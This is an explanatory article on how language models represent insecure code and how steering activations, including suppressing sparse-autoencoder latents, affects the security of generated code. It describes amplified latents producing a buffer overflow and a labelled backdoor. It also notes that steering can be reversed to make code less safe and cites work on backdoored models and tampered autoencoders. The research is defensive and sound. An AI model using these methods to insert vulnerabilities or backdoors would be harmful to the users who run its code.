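# Insecure-code features in language models and steering toward secure code

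## Background: code weaknesses, sparse autoencoders and steering

Insecure-code features are patterns in a language model's internal activity that grow stronger when the model reads or writes code with a security weakness. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including code, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since 2024, researchers have found activation patterns that respond to SQL injection, buffer overflows, hard-coded passwords and hidden backdoors. They have also altered those patterns while a model was writing, to see whether the code became safer or less safe. Steering means altering activations during generation without changing the model's trained weights.

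### How often model-written code is vulnerable

Models still write a good deal of vulnerable code, which is the practical reason for this work. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models on 119 small programming tasks in five languages, with 100 programs per task from each model. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another attacked it with an input crafted to trigger a particular weakness. The prompts did not ask for secure code. Among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of all programs that worked but were vulnerable to the attack ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of the Gemini programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

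Sources differ on whether generated code is becoming more secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship in every family wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one they tested. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models and describes it as flat over four years, with the best recent model at 68%. Veracode sells code-security testing, so its figures deserve some caution, but neither source supports the view that the problem will soon go away without intervention.

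Researchers identify weaknesses by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each number refers to a type of mistake rather than a vulnerability in a particular product. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which unescaped input reaches a web page. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which input selects a file that the programmer did not mean to expose. CWE-125 is an out-of-bounds read, a memory error typical of C.

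SQL injection, CWE-89, makes a convenient small example. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and this line of Python builds a query by gluing the user's input into the query text:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a name turns the condition into one that is always true, and the database returns every row in the table. The parameterised version sends the query and the input separately:

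```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the database treats whatever fills it as a value, never as SQL. Both lines return the same rows for an ordinary name, so ordinary functional tests do not reveal the difference. The lines also differ by only a few tokens. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that vulnerabilities are often this local: one call to the C function `gets` instead of `fgets`, or a loop that runs one step too far, can compromise a whole program. This makes code attractive for steering, since a small intervention at the right token might be enough to prevent a vulnerability.

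### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and carries that vector up through the stack. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. If aₗ stands for the residual stream after layer l, then

a′ = aₗ₋₁ + Σₕ h(aₗ₋₁)

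aₗ = a′ + MLP(a′)

Here each h is an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one and produces its own output vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several steering studies use, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Its residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each head's output is a vector of 128.

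Because the layers communicate by adding to a shared vector, an experimenter can also add to it, and every later layer will receive the altered sum. Choosing what to add is harder. Most work in this area rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. A related idea, superposition, holds that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If that is right, none of the 4,096 numbers will represent "SQL injection" on its own, and experimenters need a method for finding the direction that does.

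### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

One such method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. These components are called latents, or features in many papers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Among millions of latents, they found some for vulnerabilities and backdoors in code.

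The encoder computes how active each latent i is on an activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents, where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i and b is a constant vector:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

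Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the sum moves away from the original vector. The remaining term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and so pushes the SAE to represent each token with few latents. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the SAE could bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

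Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any given token. About 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The SAE's reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A vulnerability signal in the unexplained part, up to 35% of the variance, would not show up as a latent.

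An SAE is trained on unlabelled activations, so its latents have no labels at first. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and read the highest-ranked ones. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each latent they discuss. If nearly all of a latent's top passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers label it "Golden Gate Bridge".

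Such a label is a hypothesis about a few extreme cases. Templeton and colleagues checked a handful of latents further by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly a thousand activating passages for each latent matched the proposed description. Strong activations matched the descriptions well and weak ones less so. This tests specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, proved much harder to measure. The difference matters for security because a latent whose top passages all contain unsafe code may still not fire on most unsafe code. Reading passages also doesn't show whether the latent affects what the model writes, which can only be tested by intervening on the latent.

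### Clamping a latent and adding a vector

Clamping holds latent i at a chosen value c, whatever its activation would otherwise have been:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Take a toy residual stream of two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a latent with direction dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Let the encoder use the same vector with no constant, so that the activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Clamping to c = 0 suppresses the latent:

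x′ = (2, 1) + (0 − 2)(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Applying the encoder to the new vector gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as expected. Clamping the same latent to c = 10 would amplify it and give x′ = (6.8, 7.4). The formula adds a correction to x rather than replacing x with its reconstruction x̂, so whatever the SAE failed to capture is preserved. In a real SAE, the encoder and decoder vectors differ and the directions overlap, so clamping one latent can slightly change neighbouring latents.

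The other intervention needs no SAE. It adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

With x = (2, 1) again, v = (−1, 2) and α = 0.5, the result is x′ = (2, 1) + (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, 2). With α = −0.5, it is (2.5, 0). If v points toward secure code, changing the sign of α pushes toward insecure code, so any steering method that makes code safer can also be used to make it less safe.

Suppressing a latent does nothing at tokens where the latent is already zero, which for most latents is nearly every token. Adding a vector at every token shifts the activations by the same amount each time, even at closing brackets. The value of α must be large enough to change the code but small enough not to break it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) reports that one of its vectors produced empty strings, repeated tokens and text that was not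 code when α exceeded 3. Values of α do not carry over from one study to another, since Yan and Yao first divide each component of v by the standard deviation of the activations in that component, while Wendlinger and colleagues add v without this normalization.

### Directions from labelled examples

The vector (−1, 2) in the toy example could have come from four programs. Suppose two secure programs give activations (1, 3) and (3, 3), and two vulnerable ones give (2, 1) and (4, 1). The averages are (2, 3) and (3, 1), and subtracting the vulnerable average from the secure one gives

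v = (2, 3) − (3, 1) = (−1, 2)

To build a meaningful mean-difference vector, researchers use contrastive pairs, each a secure and a vulnerable program for the same task, so that the programming language, the subject and the wording of the request cancel out in the subtraction. Yan and Yao had the model itself write ten programs for each prompt, labelled them with an automatic detector, and matched secure with vulnerable programs from the same prompt.

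The cancellation is never complete, and Wendlinger and colleagues warn that a carelessly chosen data set can introduce unwanted concepts. If secure programs tend to be longer or contain more `if` statements, the average difference will include those traits too. The risk is real, because for each of the five weaknesses that Yan and Yao studied, fewer than 10% of the pairs differed by a single focused edit. The rest were restructured or rewritten.

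A linear probe uses the same labelled activations to build a classifier. It learns a weight vector w and a constant b, and estimates the probability that an activation comes from secure code as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Researchers train the probe on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it to pick the next token. Much of the steering literature concerns this difference.

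One could also steer with the probe's weight vector w, but it may differ from the mean-difference vector. For the four toy programs, w = (0, 1) with b = −2 separates secure from vulnerable perfectly without using the first number, but steering with the mean-difference vector changes that number too. The mean-difference vector includes every difference between the groups' averages, even those that aren't needed to tell the groups apart. When Yan and Yao tried steering with each vector, the mean-difference vector gave the better balance of security and correctness in eight of nine comparisons.

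Papers often use "feature" or "concept" for both SAE latents and directions built from labelled pairs. Both are vectors in the same space, but they are obtained differently. With labelled pairs, the researcher picks the concept in advance and gets one vector for it, whether or not the model has a single corresponding unit of meaning. An SAE learns its latents without being told what to look for, and a person names them afterwards. The SAE's encoder also gives each latent an activation value, which is zero when the latent is off. A mean-difference vector has no encoder or activation value of its own, so it can't be clamped to zero in the sense above. Evidence about one kind of direction therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

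### Measuring security

Most steering studies report a vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs that a detector flags for the weakness in question. The detector is usually a static analyser, a tool that examines source code without running it. The most common is GitHub's CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that security engineers have written as queries, many of them tied to CWE numbers.

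Static analysers take little effort to run and give repeatable results, but they miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check on code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Analysers can also flag code that resembles a vulnerable pattern but isn't exploitable. For these reasons, Yan and Yao say their figure should be read as a rate of *detectable* vulnerability. In their study, CodeQL supplied the labels used to build the security direction and later scored the steered programs, so a direction that only led the model away from the patterns CodeQL flags would look successful.

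Policy checks are narrower. Each is a rule, written for a particular task or weakness, about what an acceptable program must contain or avoid. For example, a rule might forbid generating a password-reset token with an ordinary random-number generator. Such a rule checks precisely what it names and nothing else, so a program can pass even if it calls the approved function with unsafe settings, or avoids the forbidden function but contains a different vulnerability.

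Security tests run the program and attack it. *BaxBench*, a benchmark of web backends, tests complete applications this way and reports successful exploits against around half of the programs that worked correctly. A failed test is strong evidence of a weakness, because the attack exploited it. Passing is weaker evidence of security, since it shows only that one attack with one input did not succeed.

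### Measuring whether the code still works

None of these instruments measures whether the program works, so an empty function would count as free of SQL injection. Steering can therefore lower a vulnerability rate by damaging the code, and the rate alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

Measuring security without checking that code works can greatly overstate a defence's benefit. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* by re-examining SVEN, a defence that places a short run of trained vectors in front of the prompt. On SVEN's own measure, which counts secure programs among those that parse and compile, 71.91% of its output was secure, 18.26 percentage points more than the same model's output without SVEN. When they also required the programs to pass unit tests, the figure fell to 29.14% and the advantage shrank to 3.07 points,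 because SVEN had made the code safer partly by making it work less often.

Their remedy was a measure with the name secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs is both correct and secure. If a model writes n programs for a task and s of them pass on both counts, then for that task

secure-pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k)

and the final score is the average over tasks. Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which eight are secure, five work and three do both. The vulnerability rate is a respectable 20%, but secure-pass@1 is only 3/10, or 30%. Fu and colleagues also define secure@1 among passing programs, the share of working programs that are secure, which here is 3/5. Other studies report the vulnerability rate and functional correctness side by side, or multiply correctness by the share of unflagged programs to get a joint score.

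Researchers measure functional correctness with unit tests or with a model acting as judge. Unit tests run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the cases their writers thought of, which is why Santos de Moura and colleagues describe passing code as "functionally plausible" rather than correct. Overly strict tests can also fail correct code, for instance by requiring an exact output string.

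A model judge reads the task and the program and decides whether the program passes. It can handle tasks that have no tests, but it does not run the program, and its verdict depends on the judging model and the wording of its instructions. Yan and Yao used GPT-4.1 and told it to ignore security flaws, so that insecure programs would not be penalized twice. The judge agreed with one of the two researchers on 467 of 500 programs. But for code injection (CWE-94), it passed 25.5% of the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B programs, while unit tests passed 43.1%. The judge and the tests agreed on whether steering helped or hurt, so a change in a judged score is probably more reliable than its absolute level.

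### SecCodePLT and CodeGuard+

*SeCodePLT* (2024) is one of two test sets that recur in the steering studies. It was first released as SecCodePLT, and a later revision changed the name and added languages. It now has about 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, across 44 risk categories based on the CWE list. The samples come from hand-checked seed tasks, each with a description, a vulnerable program, a patched program and tests for both function and security. For some weaknesses, a rule-based detector replaces the security tests. A language model then reworded the descriptions and renamed variables and functions. Variants were kept only if the patched program passed all its tests and the vulnerable one passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. The task descriptions do not mention the weakness, but an optional security reminder does, so researchers can compare a model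 with and without the hint.

Steering studies use small subsets of this data. Yan and Yao evaluated on 274 Python tasks from the original release, 70 for path traversal and 51 for each of four other weaknesses. With 51 tasks and one program for each, a single program changes a rate by about two percentage points, so a reported drop of four points amounts to two programs. The original release has no unit tests for path traversal or improper certificate validation (CWE-295), so Yan and Yao could measure correctness for those weaknesses only with a model judge.

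Fu and colleagues built the CodeGuard+ benchmark for their re-examination of SVEN. It has 91 Python and C/C++ prompts covering 34 CWEs, each with a unit test. The prompts were adapted from two older collections that tested only security, and many had to be rewritten so that the generated code could be tested. For example, one original asked for code to "unsubscribe" an email address from a MySQL database. The new version specifies that unsubscribing means deleting the entry, and uses SQLite, which stores the database in a single local file, so that the test can check whether the row was deleted. Security is still assessed by static analysis. Wendlinger and colleagues, for example, use two analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, on the same prompts. CodeGuard+ averages fewer than three prompts per CWE, so it can support a claim about secure coding in general but provides very little evidence about any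 one weakness.

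## Unsafe-code and backdoor features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic were the first to show that amplifying a latent for insecure code can make a model write insecure code. This result takes up only a few paragraphs of a long study. Templeton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAEs, which had already produced interpretable latents on a small one-layer transformer, would do the same on a large commercial model. They then searched for latents that might matter for safety, including ones related to code security, bias, deception and biological weapons.

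### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose this location because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts, and because the residual stream takes less compute to work with than the larger MLP layers. All three SAEs kept fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. A label such as 1M/570621 gives the size of the SAE and the latent's number within it.

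Larger SAE dictionaries had latents for rarer chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The researchers estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to cover a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries also split broad concepts into narrower ones. San Francisco has one latent in the smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The unsafe-code latent comes from the smallest SAE, so it may well combine weaknesses that a larger SAE would separate. The study reports no latent for a single weakness type such as SQL injection, and a rare type might not have one at any of these SAE sizes.

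### What activates the three latents

The unsafe-code latent, 1M/570621, activates on security vulnerabilities in code and in prose that discusses them. A different latent, 1M/598678, responds to the word "vulnerability" in its security sense. For most concepts, Templeton and colleagues ran a few prompts through the model and looked at which latents were most active. For unsafe code, they instead trained a linear classifier on latent activations to distinguish secure from vulnerable programs in a small dataset. The programs came from earlier Anthropic work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

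The SAE learned this latent without labels, but the researchers used labels to pick it out of a million candidates. Their choice therefore carries some of the same risk as a mean-difference vector, because they could have picked a latent that represents some other trait the vulnerable programs shared instead of insecurity.

The study documents the code-error latent, 1M/1013764, in much more detail. The latent fires when a short Python function that adds two arguments misspells `right` as `rihgt`. It also fires on the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in English walking directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. Division by zero and a request to repeat a string −1 times also activate it. The passages that activate it in the text data include array overflows and writes to a null pointer. These are security problems as well as bugs, so this latent overlaps with the unsafe-code one, though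 probably only partially. A query open to SQL injection runs without error on ordinary input, and nothing in the study suggests that a latent for errors would respond to it.

The backdoor latent, 34M/1385669, comes from the largest SAE and activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal access checks.

Two of the three latents also respond to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Images of people getting past security measures activate the unsafe-code latent. The backdoor latent activates on images of hidden cameras and audio recorders, a piece of jewellery with a USB drive inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Templeton and colleagues chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the examples show that these responses exist but not how consistent they are.

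The researchers consider this generalization a hopeful sign, because a latent that recognizes a concept in an unfamiliar form may also work in untested situations. The same breadth could be a drawback for steering code, because if a direction represents evading security in general, steering along it could change much more than one line of C.

The study checked specificity numerically for only four latents, those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The labels on the unsafe-code and backdoor latents rest on example passages, pictures and the steering results.

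### A missing byte

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping one latent at every token. They expressed each clamped value as a multiple of the largest activation they had seen for that latent in the SAE's training data. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum, and at around 100 times the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Interesting effects usually required values outside the observed range. The researchers suspect this is because related latents normally rise together, while their intervention changed only one.

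With the unsafe-code latent at five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that copied a string into too little memory. The unsteered model wrote the same program correctly. The original string was "Hello, World!", but a five-letter string makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The correct version is:

```c
char s[] = "hello";
char *copy = malloc(strlen(s) + 1);
strcpy(copy, s);
free(copy);
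```

The steered version left out the `+ 1` and the call to `free`:

```c
char s[] = "hello";
char *copy = malloc(strlen(s));
strcpy(copy, s);
```

C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so "hello" takes up six bytes. The function `strlen` counts only the letters and returns 5. `malloc` then reserves five bytes, but `strcpy` copies the zero byte too and writes six:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
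|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` writes | h | e | l | l | o | zero byte |
| `malloc(strlen(s))` reserves | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `malloc(strlen(s) + 1)` reserves | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program writes the sixth byte outside the reserved memory. This is a buffer overflow, specifically an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The program would probably still print the right word and pass an ordinary functional test, because memory allocators usually round small requests up. If the string's length leaves no spare space, the zero byte overwrites something else, which can crash the program or help an attacker exploit it.

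The missing `free` causes a memory leak. The leak does no harm in a program that ends immediately, but a server that leaks memory on every request eventually runs out.

The steered program also left out the line break in its print statement, which has nothing to do with security. All three changes leave out small things that a careful programmer would include. One example isn't enough to tell whether the latent represents "insecure code" or something closer to "careless code".

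Templeton and colleagues present this program as an illustration. They don't report how often the overflow appeared over repeated runs, or a vulnerability rate over a set of tasks. They also report no control in which an unrelated latent was clamped equally strongly while the model wrote the same program, so the overflow might partly be a general effect of extreme clamping.

In another experiment, they clamped a latent for functions that perform addition to five times its maximum and asked the model what a function that multiplies 1 by 2 would return. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This shows that an extreme clamp can cause a specific mistake rather than general confusion, which supports their reading of the overflow. It also shows that a latent unrelated to security can make the model get code wrong.

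### A backdoor that announces itself

Amplifying the backdoor latent led the model to write code that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it. The code had helpful comments and variable names such as `socket_backdoor`.

Unlike a real backdoor, the one in the output is labeled, so it resembles a teaching example. This fits a latent that activates on *discussions* of backdoors. Templeton and colleagues did not test whether the latent would activate on a disguised backdoor in otherwise ordinary code, or while a model was writing one. A warning signal would be most valuable in those cases.

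A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no later study that steers a latent for the concept of a backdoor and examines the resulting code, though one may exist. In the nearest work, "backdoor" instead means a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a trigger in the prompt activates. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with a tampered copy on the same triggered prompts, identifies the SAE latents whose activations differ most, and treats them as candidates for suppression or amplification. These latents indicate that a model has been compromised, whatever it has been trained to do when triggered. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a maliciously altered SAE can make an otherwise unchanged model insert unrequested code.

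### From detecting a concept to causing a behaviour

Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond reliably to something without affecting what the model does next. One way to check is ablation, which means setting the latent to zero at a token and seeing how the model's prediction changes. Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every latent at every token, so the researchers often used an estimate called attribution, which takes less compute.

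Attribution starts from two possible next tokens, A and B. The model gives each a score, its logit, and the gradient g describes how the difference between the two scores changes as the residual stream moves in each direction. The attribution of latent i is then

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) (g · dᵢ)

where fᵢ(x) is the latent's activation and dᵢ its direction. Suppose g = (1, 0). A latent with activation 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8) has attribution 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Another with activation 10 and direction (0, 1) has attribution 10 × 0 = 0. The second latent is five times as active but has no estimated effect on the choice between A and B.

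In Claude 3 Sonnet, too, attribution predicted ablation effects better than activation did. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The latent for California, a necessary step toward "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activation. Across this prompt and one about a man's feelings, the correlation with ablation effect was 0.12 for activation and about 0.81 for attribution.

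The result is a reason not to assume that the latent most active on vulnerable code is the one that makes the model write it, though it comes from only two prompts, neither of which involves code. For the C program above, an experimenter could compare the scores of `)` and `+` just after `strlen(s)` and find which latents push the model toward closing the bracket early. The study reports no such analysis for the unsafe-code latent.

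Clamping the latent at five times its maximum gives limited causal evidence that pushing the model far along this direction can produce an overflow. The latent never reached such a value on its own in the data the researchers examined, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction is responsible when the unsteered model makes the same mistake. The researchers say something similar about hateful text they produced by clamping another latent, which doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal operation.

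The researchers write that many of the latents seem plausibly useful for safety, but that the study does not show that any of them are. They also warn that a latent's effects on later computation might differ from what the passages that activate it suggest, although they had seen no evidence of this.

### The comparison with few-example vectors

If a few labelled examples were enough to build a good steering vector, training an SAE with millions of latents would be hard to justify for steering. Templeton and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce some of their results without an SAE. They chose seven concepts for which clamping a latent had worked and one or two positive and negative texts had been enough to find that latent. They built mean-difference vectors from the last-token activations of the same texts, then added them at various strengths, which they adjusted by hand.

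The difference vector steered about as well as the latent in two of the seven cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, including code errors, only the latent steered usefully. The code-error latent was the only code latent in the comparison, so the study has no equivalent comparison for unsafe code or backdoors.

The design favoured the latents because all seven concepts were ones where clamping had already succeeded, so the comparison could not reveal a case in which the difference vector worked and the latent failed. The researchers also judged success by reading outputs. The difference vector came from only one or two texts on each side, so incidental differences in subject and wording were unlikely to average out, whereas the SAE's direction came from training on a very large body of text.

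Templeton and colleagues say that with more examples, vectors built without an SAE may work as well as latents or better, and they leave a rigorous comparison to others. They see the main advantage of SAEs as uncovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. An SAE also needs to be trained only once, after which a new concept usually takes only a few prompts to locate. Both advantages are weaker for unsafe code, since security researchers already know what they are looking for, and Templeton and colleagues still needed a labelled data set to find the latent.

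### Turning a code latent down

The code-error latent is the only code latent that the study tried reducing. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to minus five times its maximum, which does much more than switch it off, because a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The prompt was a Python session in which the function containing the typo `rihgt` had just been called with 1 and 2. Without steering, the model correctly predicted an error message, but with the latent clamped it predicted the answer 3, as though the typo weren't there. When the function was correct, raising the latent to three times its maximum made the model predict an error.

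When the researchers added a prompt for a new line of code and kept the negative clamp, the model rewrote the function without the typo. They call this result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

The two negative results have different implications for security. Rewriting the function fixes the bug, but predicting 3 means the model has stopped taking the bug into account. If a model relies on a latent to recognize a flaw, turning the latent down may make it overlook the flaw instead of avoiding it. The study reports no experiment that held the unsafe-code latent at zero or below, so it is unknown which of the two would happen.

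## Suppressing vulnerability latents found by a sparse autoencoder: THEA

*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (El Husseini, Izza and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing whether turning down insecure-code representations makes code safer. The paper, for ICSE, one of the main software engineering conferences, describes THEA, a tool from the National University of Singapore and the French research organisation CNRS. El Husseini and colleagues applied THEA to Llama 3.1 and report an overall security improvement of around 15% across 30 types of vulnerability.

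### How THEA intervenes

THEA first identifies representations in the model that contribute to vulnerable code and separates them from its other representations. Then, as the model generates output, THEA detects when the model is about to use one of these representations and modifies that step. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on more examples, whereas THEA intervenes in the run in progress.

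The paper's abstract calls the first stage "disentangling" but does not mention an SAE or specify the layer and tokens where THEA intervenes. SAEs are designed to separate overlapping representations, so THEA plausibly suppresses SAE latents, but this is an inference. The rest of this account describes how such a method generally selects and suppresses latents.

Selection is difficult because an SAE has thousands or millions of latents. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents in two ways when they studied whether generated code was correct. For latents that predict correctness, they used the t-statistic. Applied to a weakness, it would be

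t = (mᵥ − mₛ) / √(sᵥ²/nᵥ + sₛ²/nₛ)

where mᵥ and mₛ are the latent's average activations on vulnerable and secure programs, sᵥ² and sₛ² are the variances, and nᵥ and nₛ are the numbers of programs. For latents to steer with, they used separation scores. In its usual form, a separation score is the share of one group on which the latent is active minus the share of the other group.

The two rankings can disagree. Suppose a latent averages 4 on 100 vulnerable programs and 3 on 100 secure ones, with a variance of 2 in each group. Then t = 1/0.2 = 5, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. But if the latent is active on every program in both groups, its separation score is zero. The latent carries some information about security, but switching it off would disturb secure programs nearly as much as vulnerable ones.

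The choice of secure programs matters just as much. Imagine two latents, one for any SQL query and one for user input glued into a query, and count how many programs out of ten activate each:

| Hypothetical latent | Vulnerable to SQL injection | Secure, same tasks | Secure, unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any SQL query | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| User input glued into a query | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Against the unrelated programs, the general SQL latent has a higher separation score (1.0) than the other latent (0.9). Against programs for the same tasks, it scores zero and the other latent scores 0.8. A researcher who mistakenly used the unrelated programs for comparison would suppress the general latent, which might well reduce SQL injection, but only by making the model worse at writing database code.

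The tool would suppress the chosen latent by clamping it to zero at each new token. Suppose the model has written `WHERE name = ` and the next token is either a quotation mark, which begins the injectable version of the query, or a question mark, which begins the parameterised version. The quotation mark's score leads by 1. The latent has activation 2, and each unit adds 0.8 to that lead, so the latent contributes 1.6. Without it, the question mark leads by 0.6, and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token writes the safe query.

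The same arithmetic shows how suppression can fail. If the latent contributed only 0.5, the quotation mark would still lead by 0.5 and the program would not change. Other latents might also push toward the unsafe version, especially since large SAEs tend to split a broad concept into several narrow ones. Once the model has written the quotation mark, suppressing the latent at later tokens also has to counteract text that already leads toward the vulnerable version.

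### Reductions for each weakness

El Husseini and colleagues tested THEA on CyberSecEval, Meta's set of benchmarks for security risks in language models. They give figures for three weaknesses and an overall result:

| Weakness | CWE | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data without checking that it fits | CWE-120 | 43% |
| SQL injection | CWE-89 | 30% |
| Predictable random numbers | CWE-338 | 11% |
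| All 30 types | | around 15% |

If the overall figure is a simple average over the 30 types, the 27 types without individual figures average about 14%. The results for buffer overflows and SQL injection would then be unusually good, and the result for random numbers would be only slightly below typical.

Percentages like these can be relative reductions or reductions in percentage points. If 30% of a model's programs were vulnerable, a relative reduction of 15% would lower the rate to 25.5%, while a reduction of 15 percentage points would lower it to 15%. "Reduces buffer overflows by 43%" most naturally means a relative reduction, which leaves 57% of the overflows in place. *PurpCode* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about code security, also reports a relative change on the same benchmark, CyberSecEval. Its model scored 80.8% on the code-writing tasks and the next best scored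 72.3%, a difference of 8.5 points that the paper calls a 12% advantage.

A result for one weakness is less reliable when it rests on few prompts. *aiXamine* (2025), which presents a platform for testing the safety of language models, used version 3 of CyberSecEval, which had 3,832 prompts across eight programming languages and 50 CWEs. That is an average of about 77 prompts per CWE and fewer than ten for each combination of CWE and language. If El Husseini and colleagues used a similar version, their average across 30 weakness types is more reliable than the result for any one type, and the 11% for CWE-338 could amount to a handful of programs.

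CyberSecEval's detector is another source of uncertainty. It originally found insecure code by pattern matching, which can be inaccurate, so the PurpCode researchers replaced it with Amazon's CodeGuru analyser. The aiXamine researchers used Code Shield, a static analyser released with Llama 3, and cite an accuracy of around 90% for it.

Random detector errors would probably make THEA look less effective than it is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable and a detector misclassifies 10% of both vulnerable and secure programs. It flags 270 vulnerable programs and 70 secure ones, 340 in all. If steering then fixes 45 of the vulnerable programs, a true reduction of 15%, the detector flags about 304, and the measured reduction is only 11%. Systematic errors can make THEA look more effective than it is. A detector that looks for `strcpy`, C's unchecked string copy, would record an improvement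 if the model replaced it with an equally unchecked loop.

That possibility matters most for CWE-120, where THEA does best. Many of these overflows come from calling a function such as `strcpy`, which is easy to detect by pattern matching and often has a safer replacement. Changing one function name can fix the program, and the detector can easily pick up that change. This may be why the reduction is so large, but someone would have to check the rewritten programs manually to know how many are really safer.

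### Weak random numbers and the warning

CWE-338 covers the use of a predictable random-number generator where security depends on nobody guessing the result. These two lines of Python both produce a six-digit code:

```python
code = random.randint(100000, 999999)
code = secrets.randbelow(900000) + 100000
```

Python's `random` module is designed for simulations and games, and someone who sees enough of its output can predict what comes next. The `secrets` module uses the operating system's secure generator. Using `random` is a vulnerability in code that resets a password, but it is fine in a program that draws raffle tickets.

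This may be why suppression helps less here. A string glued into an SQL query is usually a mistake wherever it occurs, whereas `random.randint` is only wrong in some programs. A latent for calls to `random` would be active in both the raffle and the password reset. Suppressing it also doesn't supply the alternative, because the model still has to score `secrets` highly enough to choose it. El Husseini and colleagues don't say in their abstract why the reduction was small, so these are only possible explanations.

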